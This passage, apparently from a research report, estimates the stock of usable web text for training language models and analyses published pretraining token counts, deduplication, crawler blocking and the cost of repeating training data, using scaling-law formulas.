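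That test favours strict filters. A run of 138 billion tokens doesn't come close to using up the pool, so discarding more text doesn't leave it short. But training a dense model on DCLM's 3.8T tokens once, at 40 tokens per parameter, would take only about 2×10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4. A lab planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to loosen the filter or repeat the text several times.

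Mohri and colleagues studied how the best filter changes as compute grows. They trained models of different sizes, for longer and longer, on a sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. For small models, most of the filtered versions continued to give lower loss than the unfiltered text. Once models had about 330 million parameters or more and trained for long enough, the unfiltered text gave the lowest loss. The larger models could evidently learn something even from poor pages, and the filtered versions gave them less text to learn from. Mohri and colleagues also fitted a formula to runs on larger samples and projected that the whole unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens might become the best choice at about 10^30 FLOP.

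That is ten thousand times larger than the runs of 2023–2025, so labs were right to filter. But how much text is usable depends on the size of the run. A lab that needs more tokens can accept worse ones, with somewhat higher loss per token, long before it runs out. The 10 to 40 per cent in the Epoch AI estimate is better read as a reasonable filter setting for its time than as a property of the web.

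### Duplicates

The 300T estimate is weakest in how it handles near-duplicates. Common Crawl often saves the same page in many snapshots. Villalobos and colleagues avoid most of that repetition by counting web addresses instead of saved copies. But their method has no step for removing copies of the same article on different sites, or thousands of pages made from one template.

When Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots at once, their 36T tokens of English shrank to 4T. English makes up about 45 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, so equally strict deduplication of every language might leave about 9T. That is 7 per cent of the 130T in the archive, which is below the 10 to 40 per cent range. If the rest of the indexed web were similar, its 510T would contain only about 35T distinct usable tokens. That would still be enough for a dense run of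 10^26 FLOP, but not for a sparse one.

However, strict deduplication is probably too harsh, because it made worse training data. A model trained on a sample of the 4T did little better than one trained on text with all its duplicates. To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a snapshot from 2013. The roughly 31 billion tokens that strict deduplication had kept from it were worse than the text it had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists. This is probably because good pages stay online for years, so later snapshots contain them too, and the procedure kept the later copy. The text left in the 2013 snapshot came mostly from pages that had since disappeared.

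This is why the final FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot. Educating Silicon estimates that its 15T tokens contain 3T to 4T of distinct text, so one pass through FineWeb already includes the average passage about four times. Multiplying the 15T by 5 to account for repetition would count much of the same benefit twice. RedPajama-V2 also contains repeated text. Weber and colleagues removed exact copies across snapshots, but a page whose date or sidebar had changed still counted as new. This helps to explain why they kept 20.5T tokens of English, while the strict FineWeb procedure kept 4T.

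### Other languages and private text

The 510T covers all languages. A lab that wanted only English would have had about 45 per cent of it, or about 46T usable tokens if a fifth of that passed the filters. That is enough for a dense run of about 3×10^26 FLOP, or a sparse one of about 10^26 at 120 tokens per parameter. Labs that also used other languages had much more text. In RedPajama-V2, German, French, Spanish and Italian together total about 10T tokens after deduplication. Educating Silicon estimates that Common Crawl holds 18T tokens in other languages of the same quality as FineWeb.

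The share of web text in English is uncertain. One observatory of online languages put it at about 20 per cent in 2023. If that is right, Common Crawl over-represents English and the web is up to 2.25 times larger than Villalobos and colleagues estimated, with nearly all the extra text in other languages.

There is far more private text than public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Facebook alone holds about 100T tokens, closed platforms as a whole about 760T, and messaging apps more than 1,000T. Educating Silicon's estimates are of the same order, at 650T for stored messages and 1,200T for stored email. The 300T includes none of this text. Labs would face privacy law and public anger if they used it, much of it is chatter, and it belongs to competing companies that are unlikely to pool it.

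Meta had the easiest access to a large private supply of text, since Facebook posts may total 140T tokens by Educating Silicon's estimate. Yet Meta reportedly used none of its users' data for Llama 3. Legal risk alone may explain that, but the decision is also consistent with Meta being able to fill the 15.6T-token training set from other sources.

The 300T figure also excludes smaller public sources that are hard to collect, such as PDFs and online video transcripts (about 7T tokens on YouTube, according to Educating Silicon). Books and scientific papers matter more for their quality than for their volume.

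### Sites that closed to crawlers

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell each crawler which parts of a site it may visit. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl respects these files. After 2022, many owners began to block the crawlers that collect text for AI, which started to shrink the supply of usable web text.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 websites that feed popular training sets. It found that between 2023 and 2024 about 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, a dataset made from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, became fully restricted. Among the dataset's best-maintained and most important sites, the share was 28 per cent. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4.

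At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the largest run a lab can support grows with the square of its tokens, so losing text shrinks the run by a larger percentage than the text. A lab that lost 5 per cent of its text could support a run about 10 per cent smaller, and one that lost 45 per cent could support a run about 70 per cent smaller.

Few labs would have lost that much in 2023 or 2024, because a new block does not delete old copies. The 240T tokens in DCLM all date from before 2023, and RedPajama-V2 stops in April 2023, so both largely predate the wave of restrictions. A lab would have lost this text only if it chose to apply the new rules to pages it had already collected. The blocks matter more for newer text, and they most affect well-maintained sites such as news publishers, whose text labs most want. The archive has still grown, with FineWeb adding more than 3T tokens between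 2024 and 2026, but token counts do not show whether the new pages are as good as the missing ones.

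## How many tokens did the models of 2023–2025 train on?

By 2024 the indexed web held roughly 100T tokens of distinct usable text, but no lab had collected all of it. Published token counts show how much text labs had gathered and were willing to pay to train on. Most of these counts come from developers of downloadable models, such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't publish counts for their best models, so few are public for runs as large as GPT-4's.

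### The published counts

The table gives the number of pretraining tokens that developers reported for some of their largest models.

| Model | Developer | Released | Tokens | Parameters, total (active) | Estimated FLOP | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | Meta | February 2023 | 1.4T | 65B | 5×10^23 | 22 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 2.0T | 70B | 8×10^23 | 29 |
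| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | June 2024 | 7T | 72B | 3.0×10^24 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6T | 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18T | 72B | 7.8×10^24 | 250 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 14.8T | 671B (37B) | 3.3×10^24 | 400 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | March 2025 | 6T | 32B | 1.2×10^24 | 190 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40T | 109B (17B) | 4.1×10^24 | 2,350 |
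| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 22T | 400B (17B) | 2.2×10^24 | 1,290 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36T | 235B (22B) | 4.8×10^24 | 1,640 |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | July 2025 | 23T | 355B (32B) | 4.4×10^24 | 720 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 15.5T | 1,040B (32B) | 3.0×10^24 | 480 |

The FLOP estimates are 6 × active parameters × tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8×10^25, which matches Meta's own figure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives chip time instead, 2.664 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours for pretraining. Dividing the estimated FLOP by that time gives about 3.4×10^14 FLOP per chip per second, roughly a third of the chip's top speed. That is a normal rate for a large run, so the estimate is probably about right.

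Every model in the table except Llama 3.1 405B used less than 40 per cent of GPT-4's training computation. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B, which trained on the most tokens, each used only about a fifth. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the highest of the ratios for sparse models, Qwen3's 36T tokens would have been enough for a run of about 3×10^25 FLOP, nearly seven times the size of Alibaba's actual run.

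### What the counts include

Developers usually publish one token count, often without making clear whether it covers only distinct tokens or also includes repeats. They also differ in whether they count images and text written by other models.

| Model | Repeated text | Images | Synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | probably some | none | not stated |
| Llama 3.1 405B | very little | none | not stated |
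| Qwen2 | not stated | none | yes, amount not stated |
| Qwen2.5 | not stated | none | yes, amount not stated |
| DeepSeek-V3 | very little | none | none added on purpose |
| Qwen3 | not stated | none | yes, trillions of tokens |
| Llama 4 | not stated | included | not stated |

Meta trained Llama 1 on Wikipedia about two and a half times and on books more than twice, but used only about two thirds of the web dataset C4, according to Meta's figures reproduced in *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). Because Meta repeated its best text while it still had unused web pages, repetition does not prove that a lab had run out of text.

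Meta reported training Llama 2 on 2.0T tokens in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), but a year later gave the figure as 1.8T in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The 1.8T figure is probably the size of the collection and 2.0T the number of tokens the model processed, since Touvron and colleagues took extra samples from the most factual sources. Llama 3's tokenizer packs more characters into each token, but converting the old count would give about 1.6T, not 1.8T.

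Llama 3's token count is probably the closest to a count of distinct text. Meta kept only the latest copy of the page at each web address and removed near-duplicate documents across the whole dataset. It also deleted lines that appeared more than six times in any batch of 30 million documents. About 15T tokens remained, and the largest model processed 15.6T. When Hugging Face removed near-duplicates across all its Common Crawl snapshots, 4T tokens of English remained. About half of Meta's mix, or 7T to 8T tokens, was general-knowledge text, so Meta probably had pages that Common Crawl lacks or defined near-duplicates more narrowly.

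DeepSeek gives 14.8T tokens as both the size of its collection and the amount V3 processed, so the model trained on each document about once. Qwen3's 36T may count some documents more than once. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), every model in the family trained on over 30T tokens in a first stage, about 5T in a second stage with more science, code and reasoning, and hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents at the end. Alibaba does not say whether the second stage reused documents from the first. If it did, the number of distinct tokens would be closer to 30T.

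A reported token count can also leave out earlier training. Alibaba lists 4.5T tokens for its sparse Qwen2 model, but built it from copies of a smaller model that had already trained on 7T. Other developers collect more tokens than they use. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17T tokens sampled from a 20T mix.

Llama 4's counts are the least comparable with the others. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes Meta's description of the 40T and 22T as multimodal tokens, so they include images as well as text. Meta has not published the share that was text. Scout therefore trained on fewer than 40T text tokens, perhaps far fewer, and Qwen3's 36T may be the largest text-only count in the table.

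Qwen3's total includes trillions of synthetic tokens that Alibaba produced with its own models. It also includes trillions of tokens that a model extracted from PDF files. People wrote that text, but standard web datasets mostly lack it. Alibaba also added synthetic text to the training data for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 without saying how much. DeepSeek did not deliberately use synthetic text in V3's pretraining, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that some of the web pages the company had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any lab that crawled the web after 2022 probably has some text like this, so even a count of natural text no longer covers only human writing.

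Token counts understate the growth in training text because labs split text into tokens differently. If both of Meta's datasets had been English prose, Llama 2's 2.0 trillion tokens would be about 6 trillion characters and Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens about 61 trillion. The text would have grown almost tenfold, while the token count grew about eightfold. Code and other languages complicate this comparison.

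### GPT-4 and the other closed models

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, omits the sizes of the model and its dataset, citing competition and safety. The figure of 13T training tokens, often stated as fact, is a leak that OpenAI has not confirmed. It comes from an article that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in July 2023, based on unnamed sources, and from summaries of that article on social media.

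According to the leak, GPT-4 was a sparse model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which it used about 280 billion for each token. At 6 FLOP per parameter used per token, training on 13 trillion tokens would take 2.2×10^25 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The match is only weak support for the 13 trillion figure, because Epoch AI's estimate also relies on leaked hardware data, and the leakers may have calculated some of their numbers from others.

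The 13T also counts repeated text. SemiAnalysis reported that training went through ordinary text twice and code four times. If so, OpenAI had between 3.3T and 6.5T distinct tokens, much less than Meta had for Llama 3 two years later. The 13T comes to about 46 tokens for each of the model's 280 billion active parameters. The best advice in 2022 was 20 tokens per parameter, so OpenAI would have thought that its model had plenty. The Apple study later implied that a model with roughly one parameter in seven active should use more than 100, so OpenAI may have been short of text by that standard. Any shortage was in what OpenAI had collected, since others found far more text on the web soon afterwards.

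Less is known about other closed models. In May 2023, CNBC reported, citing internal documents, that Google had trained PaLM 2, its leading model at the time, on 3.6T tokens. Google does publish counts for its small open models, including 13T tokens for Gemma 2 27B, released in June 2024. OpenAI has not published counts for GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, nor has Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini or xAI for Grok.

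A run's compute gives a rough idea of how much text it would need, but not of how much it used. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 each took about 3×10^26 FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates only 6.4×10^25 for GPT-4.5. At 40 tokens per parameter, a dense GPT-4.5 would need 21T tokens on Epoch AI's estimate and 45T on Nesov's. At 120 tokens per active parameter, a sparse GPT-4.5 would need 36T and 77T respectively. The run's compute and the type of model are too uncertain to tell from these figures whether OpenAI was short of text.

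Grok-3 is more informative because the two estimates agree better. Both put its training run at more than ten times the size of GPT-4's, so even a dense model at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 would have needed at least 32T tokens. xAI, founded only in 2023, must have either collected about that much text, repeated the text it had, or trained a larger model on less text than was ideal.

### How fast the counts grew

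The largest published training runs used about 2T tokens in mid-2023, 15T to 18T in 2024, and 36T to 40T in April 2025. But Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which came out three months after Llama 4, trained on 15.5T and 23T.

Meta's and Alibaba's training datasets grew far faster than the roughly 2.4 times a year that Villalobos and colleagues had measured for earlier models. Meta went from 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in under 21 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Alibaba went from 3 trillion for Qwen1.5, in February 2024, to 36 trillion for Qwen3 fifteen months later, or more than sevenfold a year.

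However, both companies were catching up from a low starting point. If the 13T leak is right, GPT-4 had already trained on more than six times as many tokens as Llama 2 when Llama 2 came out. The largest known count only tripled in the two years between GPT-4's release and Scout's, growing about 1.7 times a year. At 2.4 times a year, it would have reached almost 80T by April 2025, and no developer has published a number that high for a model from this period.

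The pause in computation would have slowed token growth whatever the reason for the pause, so this slower growth alone doesn't show that text was scarce. By the square-root rule, tokens grow 2.4 times a year when computation grows about 5.8 times a year, which is close to the rate before the pause. Most leading models after GPT-4 used less than three times its computation, so they needed less than 1.7 times its tokens, or about 22T.

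Touvron and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 2T tokens because that gave a good trade-off between performance and cost. The training loss was still falling when they stopped, with no sign that the models had learned all they could. Meta soon assembled a much larger collection for Llama 3, so cost, rather than a shortage of text, seems to have set the length of its 2023 run.

### More text, but not always as good

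Alibaba's Qwen2 is the best public evidence on what happens when a lab adds text by lowering its standards. Alibaba's researchers had 7T tokens that passed their filters. They loosened the filters to get 12T and trained a model on the larger set, but it did not perform significantly better, so they used the 7T set for their larger models to save money (Yang, Yang et al., 2024, *Qwen2 Technical Report*).

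The experiment is weak evidence that the extra 5T tokens were worse, because even equally good text would have helped only a little. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, going from 7T to 12T tokens at a fixed model size lowers the loss by about 0.0075, or 0.4 per cent. A gain that small would be hard to see in benchmark scores, while the run would need 70 per cent more compute. The experiment does show that Alibaba had text it chose not to use.

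Three months later, Alibaba released Qwen2.5, trained on 18T tokens. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the company scored documents with its Qwen2 models, which let it keep more good text and discard more bad text than its older filters had. It also added code, mathematics and synthetic text, and shifted the mix from e-commerce, social media and entertainment pages toward science and technology. The report does not say whether the 18T counts repeated documents more than once.

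Alibaba needed text from PDFs, synthetic text, and many more languages (119, up from 29 for Qwen2.5) to double its token count again, to 36T for Qwen3. A good page in a new language may improve a model's English less than another good English page would. Alibaba's token count rose twelvefold in fifteen months, which shows that a lab could get far more text if it tried, but not that the last 18T tokens were as useful as the first 18T.

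The Qwen3 models performed better for their size. The 32-billion-parameter version roughly matched the older 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 overall and clearly beat it on harder science and reasoning questions. But Alibaba had also changed the training method and the mix of text, so there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the extra tokens.

Meta's two Llama 4 models are a cleaner comparison because both use 17 billion active parameters, though Maverick has nearly four times as many parameters in total. According to Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, which reproduces Meta's model card, Maverick trained on 22T tokens and Scout on 40T. In Alibaba's tests of the models before post-training, Maverick scored 85.2 on MMLU and Scout 78.3, even though Maverick had trained on about half as many tokens. The extra parameters evidently made up for the smaller amount of text.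 Meta also seems to have had enough text to train Maverick for longer, unless Scout's 40T was largely the same text repeated.

At the same time, Meta was training a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, with an announced 288 billion active parameters out of 2 trillion (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of Llama 4*). If Meta had trained Behemoth on as many tokens as Scout, it would have had about 140 tokens per active parameter. That is slightly more than Nesov's ratio of 120 for a model with one parameter in eight active, and Behemoth had about one in seven active. Such a run would take about 7×10^25 FLOP, more than three times as much as GPT-4. On these assumptions, Meta had enough tokens for a run of that size, even for a sparse model.

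Token counts are also a poor guide to how well a model predicts text. DeepSeek tested several models on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. It measured them in bits per byte, where lower is better, which allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

| Model | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Bits per byte on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 8.1T | 1.0×10^24 | 0.606 |
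| Qwen2.5-72B | 18T | 7.8×10^24 | 0.638 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8T | 3.3×10^24 | 0.548 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6T | 3.8×10^25 | 0.542 |

Qwen2.5-72B had the most tokens and the worst result, behind even DeepSeek-V2, which had less than half as many tokens and about an eighth of the computation. This is probably because Alibaba had shifted its training mix away from ordinary web pages towards science, code and synthetic text. That mix worked well for exam questions, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 85.0 on MMLU against 78.4 for DeepSeek-V2. DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched Llama 3.1 405B on the Pile with about the same number of tokens and less than a tenth of the computation.

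## What is lost by training on the same text several times?

Meta and DeepSeek each collected about 15T tokens and trained on them almost without repetition. Either company could have trained for longer by repeating the same text. So the largest run that 15T tokens could support depends on how much a model learns from text it has already seen.

In 2022 the evidence was mixed. Researchers at Anthropic found that repeating a small part of the training text many times could make a model much worse. But Meta trained Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model for scientific work, on the same 106 billion tokens for 4.25 epochs, and its loss on held-out text fell throughout. Meta didn't train a comparison model on fresh text, so nobody could tell how much better Galactica would have been with it.

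### Four passes instead of one

Muennighoff and colleagues made that comparison in 2023. They trained more than 400 models, with between 10 million and about 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens of web text. For each comparison, they kept the model size and total compute the same and changed only the number of unique tokens. Four passes through 44 billion tokens raised the loss of their 8.7-billion-parameter model by only 0.5 per cent compared with training on fresh text. Models trained for up to four passes also did about as well on benchmark tasks as models trained on fresh text.

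Many more passes did real harm. Models trained for 44 epochs got worse partway through training.

In another set of experiments, the researchers trained models of different sizes on the same small dataset for different numbers of epochs. For 100 million tokens, the Chinchilla rule gives a model of about 7 million parameters trained for a single epoch. The best results came from using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, which cut the loss by more than half but took thousands of times as many FLOP. A lab with plenty of chips and little text can therefore still improve its model a great deal, though the gain per FLOP is small.

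In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Muennighoff and colleagues still conclude that repeating text for up to four epochs makes a negligible difference to the loss.

### Effective data

To predict the loss for any number of passes, Muennighoff and colleagues modified the Chinchilla formula. They replaced D, the number of tokens processed, with the effective data, D':

D' = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

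U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant fitted to the training runs, about 15. The formula assumes that the value of a repeated token falls as e^(−R/R*). Adding up that value over R repeats gives R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)). The second pass is worth about 97 per cent as much as the same amount of fresh text, and the sixteenth about 38 per cent.

For a lab with 15T unique tokens, the formula gives these amounts:

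| Total passes | Tokens processed | Effective data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15T | 15T |
| 2 | 30T | 29.5T |
| 3 | 45T | 43T |
| 4 | 60T | 56T |
| 8 | 120T | 99T |
| 16 | 240T | 157T |

The effective data never exceeds U + U·R*, which is 240T here, however many passes the lab makes. Villalobos and colleagues used a range of gains that went up to fivefold in their estimate of the text stock. A fivefold gain corresponds to between five and six passes.

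### Three passes through 15T tokens

At Meta's ratio of 40 tokens per parameter, a dense run of 3×10^26 FLOP has about 1.1 trillion parameters and processes about 45T tokens. A lab with 15T tokens can get there with three passes. R is then 2, and the effective data is:

D' = 15T + 15T × 15 × (1 − e^(−2/15)) ≈ 43T

The lab would lose the equivalent of 2T tokens out of 45T. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, this raises the model's loss by about 0.0003, which is like losing 4 per cent of the compute. On this estimate, a lab with no more text than Meta or DeepSeek had in 2024 could have done a run about 15 times the size of GPT-4's with almost no penalty.

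The result hardly depends on the exact value of R*. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, a 2026 study from Cornell, refitted the constant and got about 8, 14 or 24, depending on the text and on the strength of weight decay, a technique that keeps a model's parameters small during training. With these values, three passes through 15T tokens count as 41T to 44T of fresh text.

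But the largest model used to derive the formula had 8.7 billion parameters, and a 3×10^26 FLOP run would train a model more than a hundred times larger. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that repetition makes a model worse.

### When an extra pass does harm

A model that sees the same text too often starts to overfit, which means it memorises that text and gets worse at predicting new text. The effective-data formula cannot represent this, because an extra pass never lowers D' and a higher D' never raises the predicted loss. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that the formula significantly underestimated the final loss of models that got worse during training.

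The Cornell study deals with this by counting repeated tokens as if they were fresh and then adding a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is:

P × R × N/U

R is again the number of epochs after the first, and P is a constant fitted to the runs. The penalty is larger for a bigger model, which can memorise more, and smaller when there is more unique text. Among 81 runs with repeated text, this version explained 95 per cent of the variation in loss, compared with 58 per cent for the effective-data formula.

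Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, arrived at almost the same rule. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text, with 5 to 300 tokens per parameter and up to 16 passes. For each one they also measured the loss of a matching model trained on fresh text. The extra loss from repetition was about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where:

z = (R − 1)N/U

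In this formula, R is the total number of epochs, so R − 1 is the number of repeats. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be checked ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. No effective-data formula can account for this result.

They also measured how much a repeated token is worth, by finding the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, whether the run was short or long. Later passes lost value quickly in short runs. At 5 tokens per parameter, the repeated tokens in an eight-pass run were worth nothing or did harm, while at 300 tokens per parameter they were still worth about 0.65 each. The number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, was about:

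2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The half-value point comes to 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter, 6.5 at 40 and about 10 at 240. A run with three passes at 40 tokens per parameter is well short of that point. Interpolating between two passes and 6.5 suggests that each repeated token in it is worth about 0.8 of a fresh one. Three passes through 15T tokens would then count as about 39T fresh tokens, a little less than the 43T from the effective-data formula.

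### Why the studies disagree about large models

The results in Anthropic's *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) seem much more alarming. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and the rest came from a small pool that the model saw many times. With a pool of 100 million tokens repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as a model half its size.

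Repetition did the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats, and little harm when the number was very small or very large. The researchers suspected that in the intermediate range the model could memorise the repeated text, but had to use much of its capacity to do so. Repetition also disproportionately damaged the model's ability to copy a passage from earlier in its input.

They extrapolated that repeating text only twice could significantly harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. That prediction assumes such a model trains on just 100 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. They noted that large models train on more text than this and would probably suffer less.

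Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, found that larger models overfit more on repeated text. They trained T5 models, which learn to fill in gaps in a text, on about 34 billion tokens, counting repeats. Some models saw mostly new text, while others saw 537 million tokens 64 times or 134 million tokens 256 times. The largest model trained on the smallest dataset did worse than a smaller model trained on four times as much unique text. When they kept 256 passes but increased the dataset from 134 million to 537 million tokens, the loss no longer got worse.

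The most recent of these warnings comes from Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They repeated the Anthropic design on models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, with a standard training length of 20 tokens per parameter. Again, a tenth of the tokens came from a small pool. The most harmful number of repeats was about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest, and it raised the loss by between 1 and 4 per cent compared with no repetition. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, this was equivalent to wasting 19 per cent of the compute for the smallest model and 33 per cent for the largest.

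These studies differ in which text they repeated and in what they kept constant when they compared models of different sizes.

| Study | Repeated text | Constant across model sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Whole dataset, 4 passes | Tokens per parameter, close to the best ratio | Loss 0.5 per cent higher |
| Hernandez and colleagues | A tenth of the tokens, from a small pool | Total tokens | Large models suffer at fewer repeats |
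| Xue and colleagues | Whole dataset, 64 or 256 passes | Unique tokens | Large models overfit more |
| *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* | Whole dataset, up to 16 passes | Unique tokens | Large models overfit sooner |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | A tenth of the tokens, from a small pool | Tokens per parameter | Loss 1 to 4 per cent higher at the worst point |

Differences in z explain much of the disagreement. If the model grows but the amount of unique text doesn't, N/U rises, which raises z and the penalty, whereas z barely changes if the text grows along with the model.

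Chai and Xiong found that when every model had the same billion unique tokens, the best number of passes over them fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they instead gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number on web text stayed close to 4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

They also fixed the total at 20 tokens per parameter, with half from a subset used eight times. The harm from repetition was then a fifth to a third smaller for a model with 1.2 billion parameters than for one with 45 million.

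The alarming results also come from experiments with a much larger z than the reassuring ones. In the four-epoch experiment on the 8.7-billion-parameter model, z was about 0.6. In the T5 experiments with 256 passes, it was in the thousands for the largest model. For a model of 1.1 trillion parameters that sees 15T tokens three times, z is 2 × 1.1/15, or about 0.15, which is milder repetition than in the four-epoch experiment.

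Chai and Xiong found that repeating a small subset many times harmed the model less than z for that subset would suggest, at least up to 32 repeats. A result about a few documents that slip through deduplication and appear hundreds of times is weak evidence about what happens when a lab deliberately trains on its whole dataset three times.

### Larger model or more passes?

A lab with a fixed amount of text and more FLOP can train a larger model, make more passes over the text, or do both. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting most of the extra FLOP into passes. The Cornell study recommends putting most of it into a larger model beyond a certain budget. In one of its tests, with 500 million unique tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP, the earlier formula gave a model of 950 million parameters and seven passes, which reached a perplexity of 19.3 (lower is better). The new formula gave 2.2 billion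 parameters and three passes, which reached 17.7.

The Cornell researchers traced the conflict to a poor baseline. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the constants for fresh text from runs by Hoffmann and colleagues instead of fitting them to their own. Those constants explained only 71 per cent of the variation in loss among Muennighoff and colleagues' single-pass runs, and refitting them raised this to 99 per cent. With the refitted constants, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula also gave an optimum with larger models and fewer passes.

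Chai and Xiong's result falls in between. Under their fitted formula, increasing model size and the number of passes together lowers the loss until about five or six passes for the datasets they studied.

In the run of 3×10^26 FLOP, the lab could avoid repeating its text by training a model of 3.3 trillion parameters once on its 15T tokens. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the loss would be only about 0.0006 higher than for 1.1 trillion parameters on 45T fresh tokens, which is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of the compute. The gap would be larger if Meta's ratio of 40 tokens per parameter is closer to the best one. The bigger model would also cost about three times as much to run per token, which is a strong reason for a company to prefer repetition.

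### The penalty in a frontier-size run

The estimates of 39T and 43T both assume that repeated text keeps roughly the same share of its value as models grow. The penalty formulas imply that this share falls, because they give the same extra loss for the same z at any scale, while the benefit of more text shrinks as datasets grow.

According to Chai and Xiong's formula, repetition adds about 0.0026 bits per byte to the loss when a model with 1.1 trillion parameters makes three passes through 15T tokens. At four bytes per token, that is about 0.007 nats per token, the unit used in the Chinchilla formula. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that training this model on 45T fresh tokens instead of 15T would lower its loss by only about 0.010, so repetition would cancel about 70 per cent of the gain.

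The table applies each published formula to this run. The last column gives the share of the compute that a lab with 45T fresh tokens could cut and still reach the same loss.

| Formula | Extra loss from repetition | Equivalent loss of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, R* = 15 | 0.0003 | 4 per cent |
| Cornell penalty, fitted to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.0004 | 4 per cent |
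| Cornell penalty, strong weight decay | 0.0011 | 11 per cent |
| Cornell penalty, standard weight decay | 0.0034 | 30 per cent |
| Chai and Xiong | 0.0073 | 52 per cent |

All five are long extrapolations. The largest models had about a billion parameters in the Cornell sweep and 361 million in Chai and Xiong's grid. Apart from a few runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, the last four rows therefore rest on models roughly a thousand or more times smaller than the one in the example.

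The most pessimistic row is probably too pessimistic, judging by two larger runs. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model that saw its text four times, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts an extra loss of about 0.03, but the measured extra loss was 0.5 per cent, or only about 0.01. For Galactica, z was about 3.7, and the formula predicts an extra loss of about 0.2. That is more than twice the reduction in loss that the later passes could have produced even with entirely new text, so the model's loss should have risen, but it fell throughout. The comparison is rough, partly because Galactica trained on scientific text with its own settings.

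The 30 per cent row is harder to dismiss. The same formula predicts an extra loss of about 0.014 for the 8.7-billion-parameter model, close to what Muennighoff and colleagues measured. The formula also predicts that the later passes would have barely improved Galactica.

In the Cornell study, strong weight decay cut the penalty from repeating text by about 70 per cent, but made models somewhat worse when they saw their text only once. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, which may partly explain why they found a larger penalty. Researchers have since developed other training methods for scarce text.

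Even if the worst row is right, the repeated run would match a fresh-text run of about 1.4×10^26 FLOP, seven times the size of GPT-4's. So having 15T tokens did not limit a lab to GPT-4's scale.

The case for repeating text is weaker for sparse models, which also need the most text. Xue and colleagues tested the effects of parameters and FLOP separately. A sparse model with twice the parameters and about the same FLOP overfit far more than the ordinary model. When they instead reused the same layers several times, which adds FLOP but no parameters, overfitting did not clearly get worse. This suggests that N in the penalty should include a sparse model's idle parameters.

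At 120 tokens per active parameter, a sparse run of 3×10^26 FLOP processes 77T tokens, so a lab with 15T would need about five passes. The effective-data formula treats these as equivalent to 70T tokens of new text. But if the model uses only an eighth of its parameters for each token, z is about 0.2 counting active parameters and 1.4 counting all of them. If the right value is 1.4, repetition could wipe out the whole gain. Nobody has published a test of this on a large sparse model, and a lab in that position could switch to a denser model.

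### Text that already repeats itself

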